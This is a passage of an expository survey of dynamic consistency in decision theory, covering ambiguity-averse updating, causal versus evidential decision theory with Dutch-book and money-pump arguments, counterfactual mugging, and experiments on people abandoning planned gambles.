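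Siniscalchi replies that the agent is not averse to information. Its two options differ both in what it learns and in whether it can commit to betting on black, and it gives up the information to get the commitment. He compares this with someone who prefers an even chance of $10 to a certain $2. The choice does not show that the person likes risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. To isolate the agent's attitude to information, one would have to let it commit in advance to a bet for each possible announcement. Hearing the announcement could then never leave the agent worse off, since it could always commit to the same bet whatever the announcement was.

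He adds that information had no value to begin with in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, and changes the example to give it some. Without the announcement, the agent must now choose between "red or yellow", worth $30, and black alone, worth nothing. If it hears the announcement first, it can bet on yellow when the ball is yellow, and on either red or black when it isn't. An agent that could commit in advance would bet on black after "not yellow". This would give it "black or yellow", worth $60, so the announcement would be worth $30 to it. An agent that can't commit will bet on red after "not yellow", which leaves it with "red or yellow", worth $30, the same as it had without the announcement. In another of his examples, with four possible states, information keeps some of its value even though the agent can't commit.

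This explains why the agent refuses the announcement, but the agent still pays $30 to avoid doing something no one is forcing it to do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may throw away his cigarettes, because he can't argue himself out of a craving. They say a way of handling ambiguity is different, because an agent that sees where it leads can adopt another. Siniscalchi doubts that this distinction is useful. He says that if an agent has thought its preferences over and kept them, a critic who calls it irrational for coping with their inconsistency is only expressing a personal taste for consistency. But he doesn't defend the naive agent, whose trades leave it worse off in every case.

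The two sides agree about the logic. An agent can't have the full range of attitudes to ambiguity, carry out every plan and ignore what can no longer happen. Siniscalchi's title refers to having to choose two of these. (The argument also assumes indifference to staging, which he points out is a substantive assumption about preferences.)

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that the preferences come from life outside the laboratory, where it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds because the people offering them often know more than the people taking them or can influence the result. If the dealer could fill the urn after seeing which colour the agent had backed, judging bets by the worst case would be an excellent policy. It is a mistake only when nobody can tamper with the urn. Siniscalchi doubts that so many people in so many countries could be making the same mistake.

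### Restricting the priors

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a fix that keeps the worst-case rule and updates every prior by conditionalization, but limits which sets of priors an agent may have. The set must be *rectangular*, meaning that if the agent combines one prior's probabilities for the reports with another prior's probabilities conditional on each report, the result must also be in the set.

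The set for Ellsberg's urn fails this test. If all 60 unknown balls are yellow, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. If all 60 are black, the probability of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 1/9, but the agent knows it is 1/3.

To make the set rectangular, one has to add all such combinations. The probability of red can then range from 1/9 to 1. A bet on "black or yellow" becomes worthless in the worst case, while "red or yellow" is still worth $30. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the announcement, so it never changes its mind. But it no longer has the preference that made Ellsberg's example interesting, and it values a bet on red at only $10 although it knows there are 30 red balls.

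One can instead keep the original set of priors and limit what the referee may announce. If he announces only whether the ball is red, the set is already rectangular, because every prior gives "not red" probability 2/3. It is also rectangular if he announces the exact colour. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that "not yellow" is an ordinary thing to learn, and that a theory of rational choice should still apply when an agent learns it.

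In exchange, the agent can solve a long problem by working backward from the end, which explains why Siniscalchi finds this approach the most popular in applied work. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) studied a similar condition for the smooth ambiguity model, in which an agent averages over the possible urns but dislikes variation between them, instead of looking only at the worst urn. They found fewer situations than one might expect in which such an agent can both carry out its plans and ignore what can no longer happen.

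An agent that knows nothing about the probabilities has a related problem. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang, 2012) connects it with a version of the martingale condition. Suppose the agent values each gamble halfway between its best and worst outcomes, a rule associated with Leonid Hurwicz. A bet that pays $100 in one of three states and nothing in the others is then worth $50. But if a referee will first say whether the state is the third, in which the bet pays nothing, the bet will then be worth either $0 or $50, and halfway between these is $25. An agent that looks only at the worst case avoids the problem here, because it values the bet at $0 with or without the announcement.

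### Updating to fit the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff took the other approach in 2007. Their agent always carries out its plan, whatever its set of priors and whatever report it hears, because its updating rule depends on the plan. After the report, it drops any priors that would make it change its mind.

For Ellsberg's urn, suppose the agent planned to bet on black and would have won $90 if the ball had been yellow. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it drops every prior on which the urn has fewer than 15 black balls. In the worst remaining case for a bet on black, the urn has 15 black balls and 30 red ones, so black has a probability of 1/3 and the bet is worth $30. A bet on red is also worth $30 in its worst case, when all 60 unknown balls are black. The agent is therefore willing to carry out its plan, and would prefer to if it dropped slightly more priors. An agent that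 would have received nothing for yellow planned to bet on red, so it keeps all its priors.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion of belief. They would ask the agent why it gave up the possibility that there are only ten black balls when it has learned nothing against it. They add that the method gives no guidance, because the agent has to find its best plan first and then choose beliefs that support it. It might as well have followed the plan and left its beliefs alone. An agent that maximises expected utility can instead wait to see which report arrives and work out only what to do in that case.

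Siniscalchi defends the method against the charge of inconsistency, since its whole purpose is to fit later preferences to the plan. But he shares some of the misgivings and offers another example. Suppose the agent knows that an urn has 30 red balls out of 90 and at most 30 black ones. Again it will bet on red or black if the ball isn't yellow. If yellow would have paid nothing, the best plan is to bet on red, and after "not yellow" the agent keeps all its priors, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1/2. If yellow would have paid as much as a winning bet, planning to bet on black is as good as planning to bet on red. To carry out the plan to bet on black, the agent must drop every prior except the one that gives each colour a probability of 1/3, and it then treats red and black as equally likely, with no ambiguity.

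Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity is supposed to depend on how much one knows, and the agent knows the same about the urn in both cases. Its beliefs differ only because of a prize it can no longer win. He points out that this problem does not arise for an agent with definite probabilities, even if its attitude to risk violates expected utility. Machina's survivor lets an earlier risk affect its choice, but it gives the $4,000 an 80 percent chance, as anyone else would.

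## Bets whose value depends on the agent's own choice

Unlike in the earlier examples, an agent's choice may affect the event it is betting on, or be evidence about it, as when a jockey bets on his own race. Such an agent can conditionalize correctly, value money linearly, care only about expected value, and still sell a bet back at a sure loss. This can happen because there is more than one way to calculate the expected value of an act, and the agent may use one when it buys and another when it sells.

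### Causal and evidential expectation

In Death in Damascus, a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory, Death will be in either Damascus or Aleppo tonight. He chose the city yesterday, using a perfect prediction of where the agent would be. The agent is in Damascus and must now stay or leave for Aleppo. Suppose that surviving is worth 1 unit to the agent and dying 0, and that the agent's credence that it will stay is 0.5. Because the prediction is perfect, the agent's credence that Death will be in Damascus is also 0.5.

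The *evidential expectation* of an act is its expected value conditional on the agent's doing it. If the agent stays, Death is in Damascus, so staying has an evidential expectation of 0. Leaving also has an evidential expectation of 0.

The *causal expectation* of an act is its expected value supposing that an intervention brings the act about and everything the act cannot influence stays as it is. Death has already chosen his city, so an intervention that kept the agent in Damascus would leave a 0.5 chance that Death is in Aleppo. Staying therefore has a causal expectation of 0.5, and leaving again has the same.

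To write this as a formula, let K range over the situations the agent might be in, such as "Death is in Damascus". Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives David Lewis's version of causal expectation, which weights each situation by the agent's present credence in it. Evidential expectation weights it by the credence conditional on the act:

causal expectation of A = sum over K of P(K) × (expected value of A in K)

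evidential expectation of A = sum over K of P(K | A) × (expected value of A in K)

Causal and evidential expectation agree about a ticket on a horse, because selling the ticket is no evidence about which horse will win. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. An agent that follows causal expectation takes both boxes, because this brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. An agent that follows evidential expectation takes only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the $1,000,000 is inside. Philosophers call the two rules causal and evidential decision theory.

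### Demski's bet

In October 2020 Abram Demski published a revised argument that these two expectations should agree for any act the agent might perform. The argument uses a bet that the agent buys and then sells back.

Before the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, a bookmaker sells it a bet for 0.20. If the agent stays in Damascus, the bet pays 0.5 minus the value of its survival, so the agent receives 0.5 if it dies and pays 0.5 if it lives. If it goes to Aleppo, the bet is void. The example assumes that the agent cares about what it leaves to its heirs.

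The agent is sure it will die if it stays, so it expects to receive 0.5 in that case. It thinks there is an even chance that it will stay, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and buys it.

While the agent is choosing a city, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 0.10. The agent now has four options. Here are their causal expectations, leaving out the 0.20 it has already spent.

| Option | Survival | Bet | Sale | Total |
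|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay and keep the bet | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| stay and sell the bet | 0.5 | none | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| leave and keep the bet | 0.5 | void | 0 | 0.5 |
| leave and sell the bet | 0.5 | none | 0.10 | 0.6 |

By causal expectation, the agent has an even chance of surviving if it stays, so the bet is equally likely to win or lose 0.5. If the agent leaves, the bet pays nothing. Selling the bet for 0.10 therefore looks better whether the agent stays or leaves. The agent sells, so it no longer holds the bet and is down 0.10 in either city.

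An agent that follows causal expectation values the bet at 0.25 when it buys because it has not yet chosen a city, and the purchase doesn't influence that choice. It treats its later choice as an uncertain event, like the weather, and has a credence about it. It supposes an intervention only when it is making the choice.

An agent that foresees the resale could refuse to buy the bet. The bookmaker can prevent this by trading with the agent later whether or not the agent owns the bet, as Demski did in an earlier version of the argument. If the agent refuses to buy, it will later accept 0.10 to take the other side of the bet, which it now expects to cost 0.25. Refusing therefore has an expected loss of 0.15, while buying and selling back loses 0.10, so the agent buys.

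The same method works for any act to which the agent gives a probability p above zero, if the act's causal expectation c differs from its evidential expectation e. If the agent does the act, the bet pays c minus the actual outcome when c is higher, or the actual outcome minus c when e is higher. Either way, the bet is worth p times the gap between c and e beforehand, and nothing by causal expectation at the moment of choice. The bookmaker needs to know c, e and p, which the agent also knows, but doesn't need to predict what the agent will do.

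Demski keeps causal expectation as the more general notion, partly because it is defined even for acts with zero probability, and does not conclude that agents should follow evidential expectation. But he holds that a good theory of causal expectation would make it match evidential expectation wherever the agent is unsure what it will do.

### Whether the agent has learned its act

A defender of the causal agent could say that the sale is an ordinary response to new information. When the agent bought the bet, it did not know whether it would stay. When it considers staying, it values the bet on the assumption that it stays.

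Demski answers that the agent observes nothing between the two offers, and that it can consider an act without knowing that it will do it. Demski adds that even if the agent did learn which act it was choosing, it would sell the bet back whichever act it was, so the resale would fail the test for being justified.

The martingale condition supports the second answer. If the agent really learned "I stay" and conditionalized, it would be certain to die in Damascus, and the bet's value would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, five times what the bookmaker is offering. If it learned "I leave", the value would fall to zero. These values average 0.25, as the condition requires. By causal expectation, the value falls to zero in both cases, so no weighted average of the two can equal 0.25.

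So the fall in value comes from a change in the weights, not from conditioning on the act. The agent never believes that it might stay and live, but half of its causal expectation of staying comes from that outcome. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020), which uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to construct a different set of bets, reaches a similar conclusion, that causal theory lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision.

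The earlier version of the argument, in Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, was more open to the defence. The agent makes a side bet as part of choosing a city, paying 1 unit for a prize of 3 if it survives. By causal expectation, the bet is worth 1.5. Once the agent has acted, it sees no chance of survival and sells its claim to the prize for 0.5, losing 0.5 overall. Because it acts between the two trades, it has learned something by the time it sells. In the revised version, it makes both trades before acting.

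### Objections to Demski's argument

The bet has no value beforehand if it concerns an act that the agent is certain not to do. If the agent is certain to do the act, the two expectations of that act are equal, because conditioning on a certainty doesn't change the agent's probabilities. An agent that knows it will take both of Newcomb's boxes therefore agrees with its evidential counterpart about the value of taking both. They disagree only about the value of taking one box, and a bet on that act is worthless to the agent because it is certain not to do it.

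This defence works in Newcomb's problem but not in Damascus. If the agent were certain that it would stay, it would be certain that Death was there too. The causal expectation would then be 0 for staying and 1 for leaving, so the agent would want to leave. If it were certain that it would leave, it would want to stay for the same reason.

Demski accepts that the argument does not apply to acts with a probability of zero. But he thinks that realistic agents rarely know for certain what they will do, since they may not have finished working out which act is best by their own standards. He also points out that philosophers expect a theory of rational choice to advise agents that do not already follow it, including agents that are unsure what they will do.

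He adds that something looks wrong even when the agent gives taking one box a probability of zero. Suppose an agent certain to take both of Newcomb's boxes accepts a cent for a promise to pay $100 if it takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. Someone then offers to cancel the promise for $1. Because the agent believes the box is empty, it would rather take one box and pay to cancel than take one box and leave the promise in place. Yet if it did take one box, a perfect predictor would have filled it and the promise would have cost nothing. Demski calls the result moderately damning, although the agent takes both boxes, keeps its cent and so loses no money.

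A different objection concerns acts done by mistake. A commenter on Demski's earlier post imagines an agent choosing between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of disrupting the agent, doing damage worth −1,000 and sending it right. The agent would almost never go right otherwise, so going right is strong evidence that a ray has struck. The evidential expectation of going right is therefore about −1,010, while the causal expectation is about −10. The evidential figure looks misleading here, because turning right would not cause the damage.

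Demski replied with an example that uses very small bets. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before choosing a direction, the agent gives up a millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if it goes right and a ray has struck. The bet's expected value at that point is two millionths. While choosing to go left, the agent regards the bet as worthless and sells it back for a tenth of a millionth, so it loses nine tenths of a millionth overall.

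But the agent sells only because it assumes that choosing to go left guarantees that it will. If it describes its options as *trying* to go left or right, trying to go left still leaves a one-in-a-million chance that a ray will send it right, so the prize keeps its value and the agent doesn't sell. The same change does not help in Damascus, because Death predicted what the agent would try to do as well as what it would do. Accidental acts therefore seem a poor basis for Demski's conclusion, and real uncertainty about one's decision seems a better one.

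A bet on an agent's choice can also change that choice. If the prize for going right unharmed is large enough, such as 12 units, going right becomes the best act, and doing it is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray. Demski answers that the bookmaker can keep his bets smaller than the difference in value between the acts. This reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In Damascus the acts don't differ in value, so a bet of any size could make the agent prefer one of them. The bet at 0.5 doesn't, because it adds nothing to either act's causal expected value.

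Demski also notes that ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, and that nobody finds it strange to bet on an election they can vote in. The comparison is imperfect because one vote rarely decides an election, while the agent's decision fully determines whether it stays.

Perhaps the deepest reply is that causal theory is a rule for acting, not for believing, so the agent never believes that staying gives it an even chance of survival and only ranks acts as if it did. This is a fair description, but the agent still takes the loss, because selling the bet is also an act and the agent uses the rule to decide whether to sell. The reply does change the diagnosis, since the agent that abandoned its plan to conditionalize, or took LSQ, had credences that changed in the wrong way, while this agent's credences stay the same between the two offers. It accepts two prices for the same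 bet on the same beliefs because it is choosing the city in one case and only expecting to choose it in the other.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make their argument without a bet on the agent's own act. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them think her prediction has a 75 percent chance of being right.

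If he buys a box, there is a 25 percent chance that it contains $3, so its evidential expectation is $0.75. That is less than the $1 price, so by this calculation he should buy neither box. The causal calculation uses his credences about what is already in the boxes. The seller cannot have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box contains money, and his credences that each is full must add up to at least 1. One of them is therefore at least 0.5, and that box has a causal expectation of at least $1.50. He buys it, expecting to gain at least $0.50.

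Once he has bought a box, he knows which one he chose and agrees with the seller that it is worth $0.75. He would then sell it back for $0.80, whichever box it was. But he might foresee this and not buy in the first place, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a trade before the offer instead of after it.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and for now he judges that purchase as he would anyone else's, so he expects it to lose $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, a certain loss, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

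It is reasonable for the buyer to pay on Monday, given what he would do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an evidential agent would also pay if it expected to reason causally on Tuesday. If there is a mistake, it is Tuesday's purchase, which never takes place. The buyer resembles Strotz's planner, who pays to remove a later choice, except that the buyer's tastes will not change.

Defenders of causal theory already accept that its followers sometimes abandon plans. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines an agent, the agent would pay to bind itself to taking one box, but afterwards it takes both. The defenders explain that the agent could affect the prediction at the earlier time but not at the later one. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that no such change occurs in their case, because the prediction is made on Sunday and the agent cannot affect it on either Monday or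 Tuesday.

The buyer could escape only by being completely unpredictable. If the seller is right 60 percent of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still finds a box that seems worth at least $1.125, and she makes 10 cents on average. People are worse at being random than they think. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that, over about 2.2 million rounds, reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost. A computer program whose code the seller can read can't escape unless it can use an outside source of randomness.

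If the buyer has a coin, the seller can empty both boxes when she sees him toss it. Tossing the coin then makes the boxes worthless, so a causal agent still prefers to choose for itself.

Some causal theorists restrict agents to *ratifiable* acts, meaning acts that still have the highest causal expectation once the agent is confident that it will do them. The buyer has no ratifiable act unless he can use a coin to randomize his choice. If he is confident that he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he is confident that he will buy neither, he expects both to be full, so buying one looks better.

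Under another amendment, the agent follows on Tuesday the plan it would have bound itself to on Monday. Buying nothing is better than paying $0.20, so this agent avoids the certain loss. It still loses on average if it first meets the seller on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it hard to say how far back such an agent should look. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the plan he would have chosen before his first decision, he takes one box, but he would take both if he hadn't had to decide about the peppermint.

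The causal theorist's smallest amendment may be to give up definite credences. The buyer could consider one probability assignment on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is, and judge each purchase by its lowest expected value across the two, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent does. He would then buy neither box here and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he would also have the same trouble carrying out his plans as other agents who use this rule.

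### Newcomb Insurance

In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed used a pair of choices to attack the main reason for taking both of Newcomb's boxes. According to that reason, agents should not choose an act if they know that a particular alternative would have left them better off. Ahmed thinks that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept it for sequences of acts, and he argues that causal agents violate the sequence version.

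The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. Before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Acts | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
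|---|---|---|
| one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| two boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| two boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the prediction is right, so once it has chosen its boxes, it bets on "accurate". But whatever the predictor expected, taking one box and betting on "accurate" pays $50 less than taking two and betting on "inaccurate". Likewise, taking two boxes and betting on "accurate" pays $50 less than taking one and betting on "inaccurate". So whichever boxes it takes, the agent chooses a pair of acts that it knows will pay less than another pair would have.

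Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that the agent never controls the pair of choices. While it is choosing boxes, it can only predict its bet, just as each prisoner in a Prisoner's Dilemma can only predict what the other will do. If the agent decides to take one box, it expects $125. Had it taken two, it would still have bet on "accurate" and ended up with $25. The $175 was never available, because getting it would also have required a different bet.

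Taking two boxes is also ratifiable, since an agent who is confident of taking both expects $25 and would get −$75 by taking one. Schwarz favours a rule that picks the best ratifiable act, so his agent takes one box and gets $125.

Schwarz accepts that this agent would not follow the plan it would choose if it could settle both acts at once. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he makes the mismatch clearer by letting the agent toss a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. An agent choosing a complete plan would toss the coin and bet on "inaccurate". This plan is worth $125 if the box is full and $25 if it is empty. The predictor fills the box half the time when the agent tosses the coin, so the plan averages $75. The agent that makes one choice at a time gets $125.

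More control leaves the agent worse off because the predictor responds to how the agent will choose. An agent that can fix both acts cannot stably intend to take one box, so it is less likely to find the box full. This weakens the case for treating every departure from the best plan as a fault, because the contents of the boxes differ between the plan and the separate choices.

Ahmed also has an example in which, he says, causal agents lose money for certain. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if someone predicted that it would press, and earns it $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If it presses and bets, it loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that an agent following his rule doesn't press the button, takes the bet and gains $0.50. More permissive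 forms of causal theory may allow it to press, though Schwarz doubts this.

The rule is less helpful in a case that Gallow raised in a comment on Schwarz's discussion. The agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the list, with A following C. A reliable predictor foresaw which box the agent would end up with. That box is empty, the next one holds $100, and the remaining one holds a bill for $100.

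Suppose the agent has chosen A, and let x be its credence that it will keep A. Keeping A has a causal expectation of −$100 × (1 − x), because A holds the bill if the predictor expected a switch to B. Switching to B has a causal expectation of $100x − $60, which is $40 higher whatever x is. The same is true of B and C. The agent therefore always pays $60 and ends up with an empty box, when it could have kept an empty box for free.

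Schwarz agrees that the case is worrying. If the agent picks its first box at random and the predictor can't foresee the result, he thinks the agent should not switch, since all three predictions are equally likely. If the predictor can foresee the result, he accepts that the agent has to switch. Here the agent cannot say that a different plan would have put it in front of worse boxes. Keeping its first box would have cost nothing, whichever box that was.

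### Arntzenius's case against evidential theory

Evidential agents avoid all of these losses, but they can also foresee that they will change their minds for no good reason. Arntzenius proposes a counterpart of Reflection for desires. If an agent's only change will be to conditionalize on new evidence, the present desirability of an act should equal the average of its expected later desirabilities. He compares the agent's better-informed later self to a friend who shares the agent's aims and has learned more, but who can only offer advice and cannot disclose what he knows. The agent should surely take the friend's advice.

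His example is a small version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time predicted that she would take only A. Otherwise, A is empty. The evidential expected value of taking only A is 0.9 × $10 = $9, and that of taking both is 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2.

Mary types her choice into a computer. Before the organiser reads it, she will see what is in the boxes. If A is empty, taking A is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1. If A is full, the figures are $10 and $11. She therefore knows now, when she rates A $7 higher, that she will soon rate both boxes $1 higher, whatever she sees. (Arntzenius supposes that she won't completely trust her memory of what she typed, so that both acts still have some probability.)

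Mary's credences obey the martingale condition, but her *conditional* credences need not. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to type either choice. Her credence that A is full is then 0.5, and after looking it will be 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Her credence that A is full *given that she takes A alone* is 0.9, but after looking it will also be 1 or 0, which again averages 0.5. Evidential expectation depends on conditional credences, so its average after looking can differ from its current value. Causal expectation depends on unconditional ones. The causal expectation of taking both boxes is $6 now and will be $11 or $1 after looking, which averages $6.

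One could object that it doesn't matter how Mary rates a choice she has already made. Arntzenius gives another case in which the agent still has to act. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win.

If the agent hears that it will win its bet, it expects to gain $1 by backing the Yankees or $2 by backing the Red Sox. If it hears that it will lose, it expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. An evidential agent therefore bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, and loses an average of $0.70 a game. An agent that always backs the Yankees gains an average of $0.70. Before the announcement, the evidential agent would also have preferred to back the Yankees. If it already had a bet on them, it would pay up to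 $1 after either announcement to exchange it for a bet on the Red Sox. It therefore fails the test for a justified resale, even though its possible evidence forms a partition and it conditionalizes correctly.

Ahmed replied that a fair comparison must use what the agent can foresee from its own evidence. Once the agent has heard that it will win, it can foresee that betting on the Red Sox will pay more. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz objects that this assumes evidential expectation is the right measure of what an agent can foresee. He thinks that comparing different agents' winnings always begs the question, because the two sides disagree about which agents face the same choice. In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, Ahmed and Price (2012) also argue that the example is subtly incoherent.

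In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that evidential decision theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. But they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because several rival theories also recommend taking one box.

Demski claims that evidential agents keep to their plans if what they do on one branch of a decision tree makes no difference to the other branches. The agent betting on baseball does not meet this condition, because what it hears depends on how it would respond. If it would back the Yankees after hearing "you will lose", it will hear those words only when the Yankees are going to lose, but if it would back the Red Sox, it will hear them in most games.

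### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case in which both causal and evidential agents abandon their plans. Omega, a being that never lies and predicts the agent's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average |
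|---|---|---|---|
| pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth $4,950 more than the plan to refuse. Suppose the coin lands tails and Omega asks for the money. The agent conditionalizes, and its credence in heads falls to zero. Paying would now cost it $100 and bring it nothing, so it refuses.

The agent has made no error in learning. The value of the plan to pay satisfies the martingale condition, since $10,000 and −$100 average $4,950. But the payoffs in the heads column depend on what the agent would do after tails. The agent with the first horse could plan for a bad report separately, because its choice after a bad report didn't affect what it would receive after a good one. Here almost all the value of paying after tails comes from the case where the coin lands heads, and once the agent learns that the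 coin landed tails, it no longer counts that value.

This reversal also differs from the resale in Damascus, which happens whatever the agent learns. Here, the agent wants to abandon the plan only if it sees tails. After heads, it is glad to be someone who would have paid.

The argument for paying is that agents who pay end up richer on average. Omega might equally have said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I predicted that you would refuse." The agent would then have wished to be the kind that pays, and it can be that kind only by paying when asked. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent that follows *updateless decision theory* pays. Such an agent chooses the policy that looked best before its evidence came in, instead of the act that looks best afterwards. LessWrong also reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that most people would pay if they thought of Omega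 as a regular part of their environment that often made such requests. But repetition changes the problem, because paying today then improves the agent's prospects tomorrow, and a causal agent could pay for that reason alone.

One commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar version. A prize company is down to its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel they owed him the $100, although he could have given them the winnings only if he had bought the other ticket. But they also have a friendship to protect, and he might do them another favour, whereas Omega will never return.

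The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid after the other result. An agent that pays after either result is certain to gain $9,900. One that considers only its actual branch gets nothing, and would abandon the better plan whatever it learned. An evidential agent might still pay for its usual reasons, since its paying after heads is good evidence that it would have paid after tails.

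The case against paying is that the coin has landed tails, the agent knows it, and no one will ever receive the $10,000. Nesov stipulates that the payment will change nothing else in reality. A policy that was worth having before the toss may require an act that does no good afterward, and the agent now has to choose whether to perform that act.

Critics have also asked why the agent should prepare for Omega rather than for some other being, such as one that gives $10,000 to those who would refuse to pay Omega. If p is the probability, judged in advance, of meeting this being instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A defender can answer that Omega is standing in front of the agent, whereas there is no sign of the other being. But the agent acquired that evidence along the way,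 and a defender who lets the agent use it has to explain why the agent should ignore how the coin landed. The peppermint case raised the same problem of how far back to look.

Nesov's agent also differs from a resolute one in that it first hears of the game after the toss, so it has no earlier plan to keep. Anyone who says it should pay has to hold that it is bound by a plan it *would* have made. An agent that knew of the game beforehand would have an easier solution, which Nesov mentions. It could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay Omega. After tails, paying would then cost $100 and refusing would cost $1,000, so the agent would still have reason to carry out its plan after learning the result.

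## Experiments on people and predictive models

The earlier examples specified what the agent believed and wanted. When a real person changes a plan, an experimenter has to work out whether that person learned something in between. One way is to ask people what they will do after each possible result, and to make sure that the result has no bearing on the remaining choice.

### Planning a second gamble

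Barkan and Busemeyer (2003), in *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point*, gave participants two gambles in a row. Participants had to play the first. Before playing it, they planned whether to take the second for each possible result of the first. Once they knew the result, they chose again.

The result of the first gamble is no evidence about how the second will turn out. It does change how much money the participant has, and someone who has just won might reasonably want to take more or less risk. But participants could allow for that when planning, so a consistent participant's final choice should match the plan.

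After a win, people often turned down second gambles they had planned to accept, and after a loss they often accepted gambles they had planned to refuse. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, report that Barkan and Busemeyer's participants already planned to bet more after a loss than after a win, so the experience of winning or losing widened the gap. Random errors in the final choices would have narrowed it, because they pull acceptance rates towards one half.

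Barkan, Danziger and colleagues, in *Framing reference points*, describe a common explanation that people ignore the first result when they plan but count it when they choose. Suppose a woman feels a gain as the square root of its size in dollars and a loss as twice the square root. An even chance of winning or losing $100 is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 to her, so she plans to refuse it as a second bet. Once she has lost $100 on the first, refusing leaves her at −20. Accepting would either bring her back to zero or double her loss, which she would feel as −28.3. The average is −14.1, so she accepts. If she had counted the loss when she made her plan, she would have planned to accept.

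This is departure in the strict sense, and news about the gamble can't explain it. But participants may not have known in advance how a loss would feel, and finding out is a kind of learning. Consistent planners could then change their minds mostly in one direction, as with Strack and Taubinsky's snacks. The experiment also doesn't show which choice was the mistake. The woman in the example might be too timid when she plans or too reckless when she is losing.

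### Choosing before or after a draw

Some people plan to gamble if they survive a draw, but prefer the certain prize once they have survived it. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used four principles to analyse this reversal and tested them with real money. *Reduction* requires people not to care whether a risk is resolved in one stage or several, and *separability* requires them to ignore what can no longer happen. *Timing independence* requires them to choose the same option whether they commit before the draw or decide after surviving it, and *frame independence* requires them to make the same choice however the options are described.

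Many people have the pair of preferences that Kahneman and Tversky reported, and anyone who has both must violate at least one of the four principles. Cubitt and colleagues found that participants violated timing independence, and according to Heimer and colleagues it was the only one of the four that they violated.

Someone who survives such a draw has not yet won or lost any money, so the explanation that fitted the two gambles does not obviously apply here. The experimenters also compared different groups of people instead of asking the same people twice, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer merely to look consistent. But this means the result concerns proportions in groups and does not identify any individual who made a plan and broke it.

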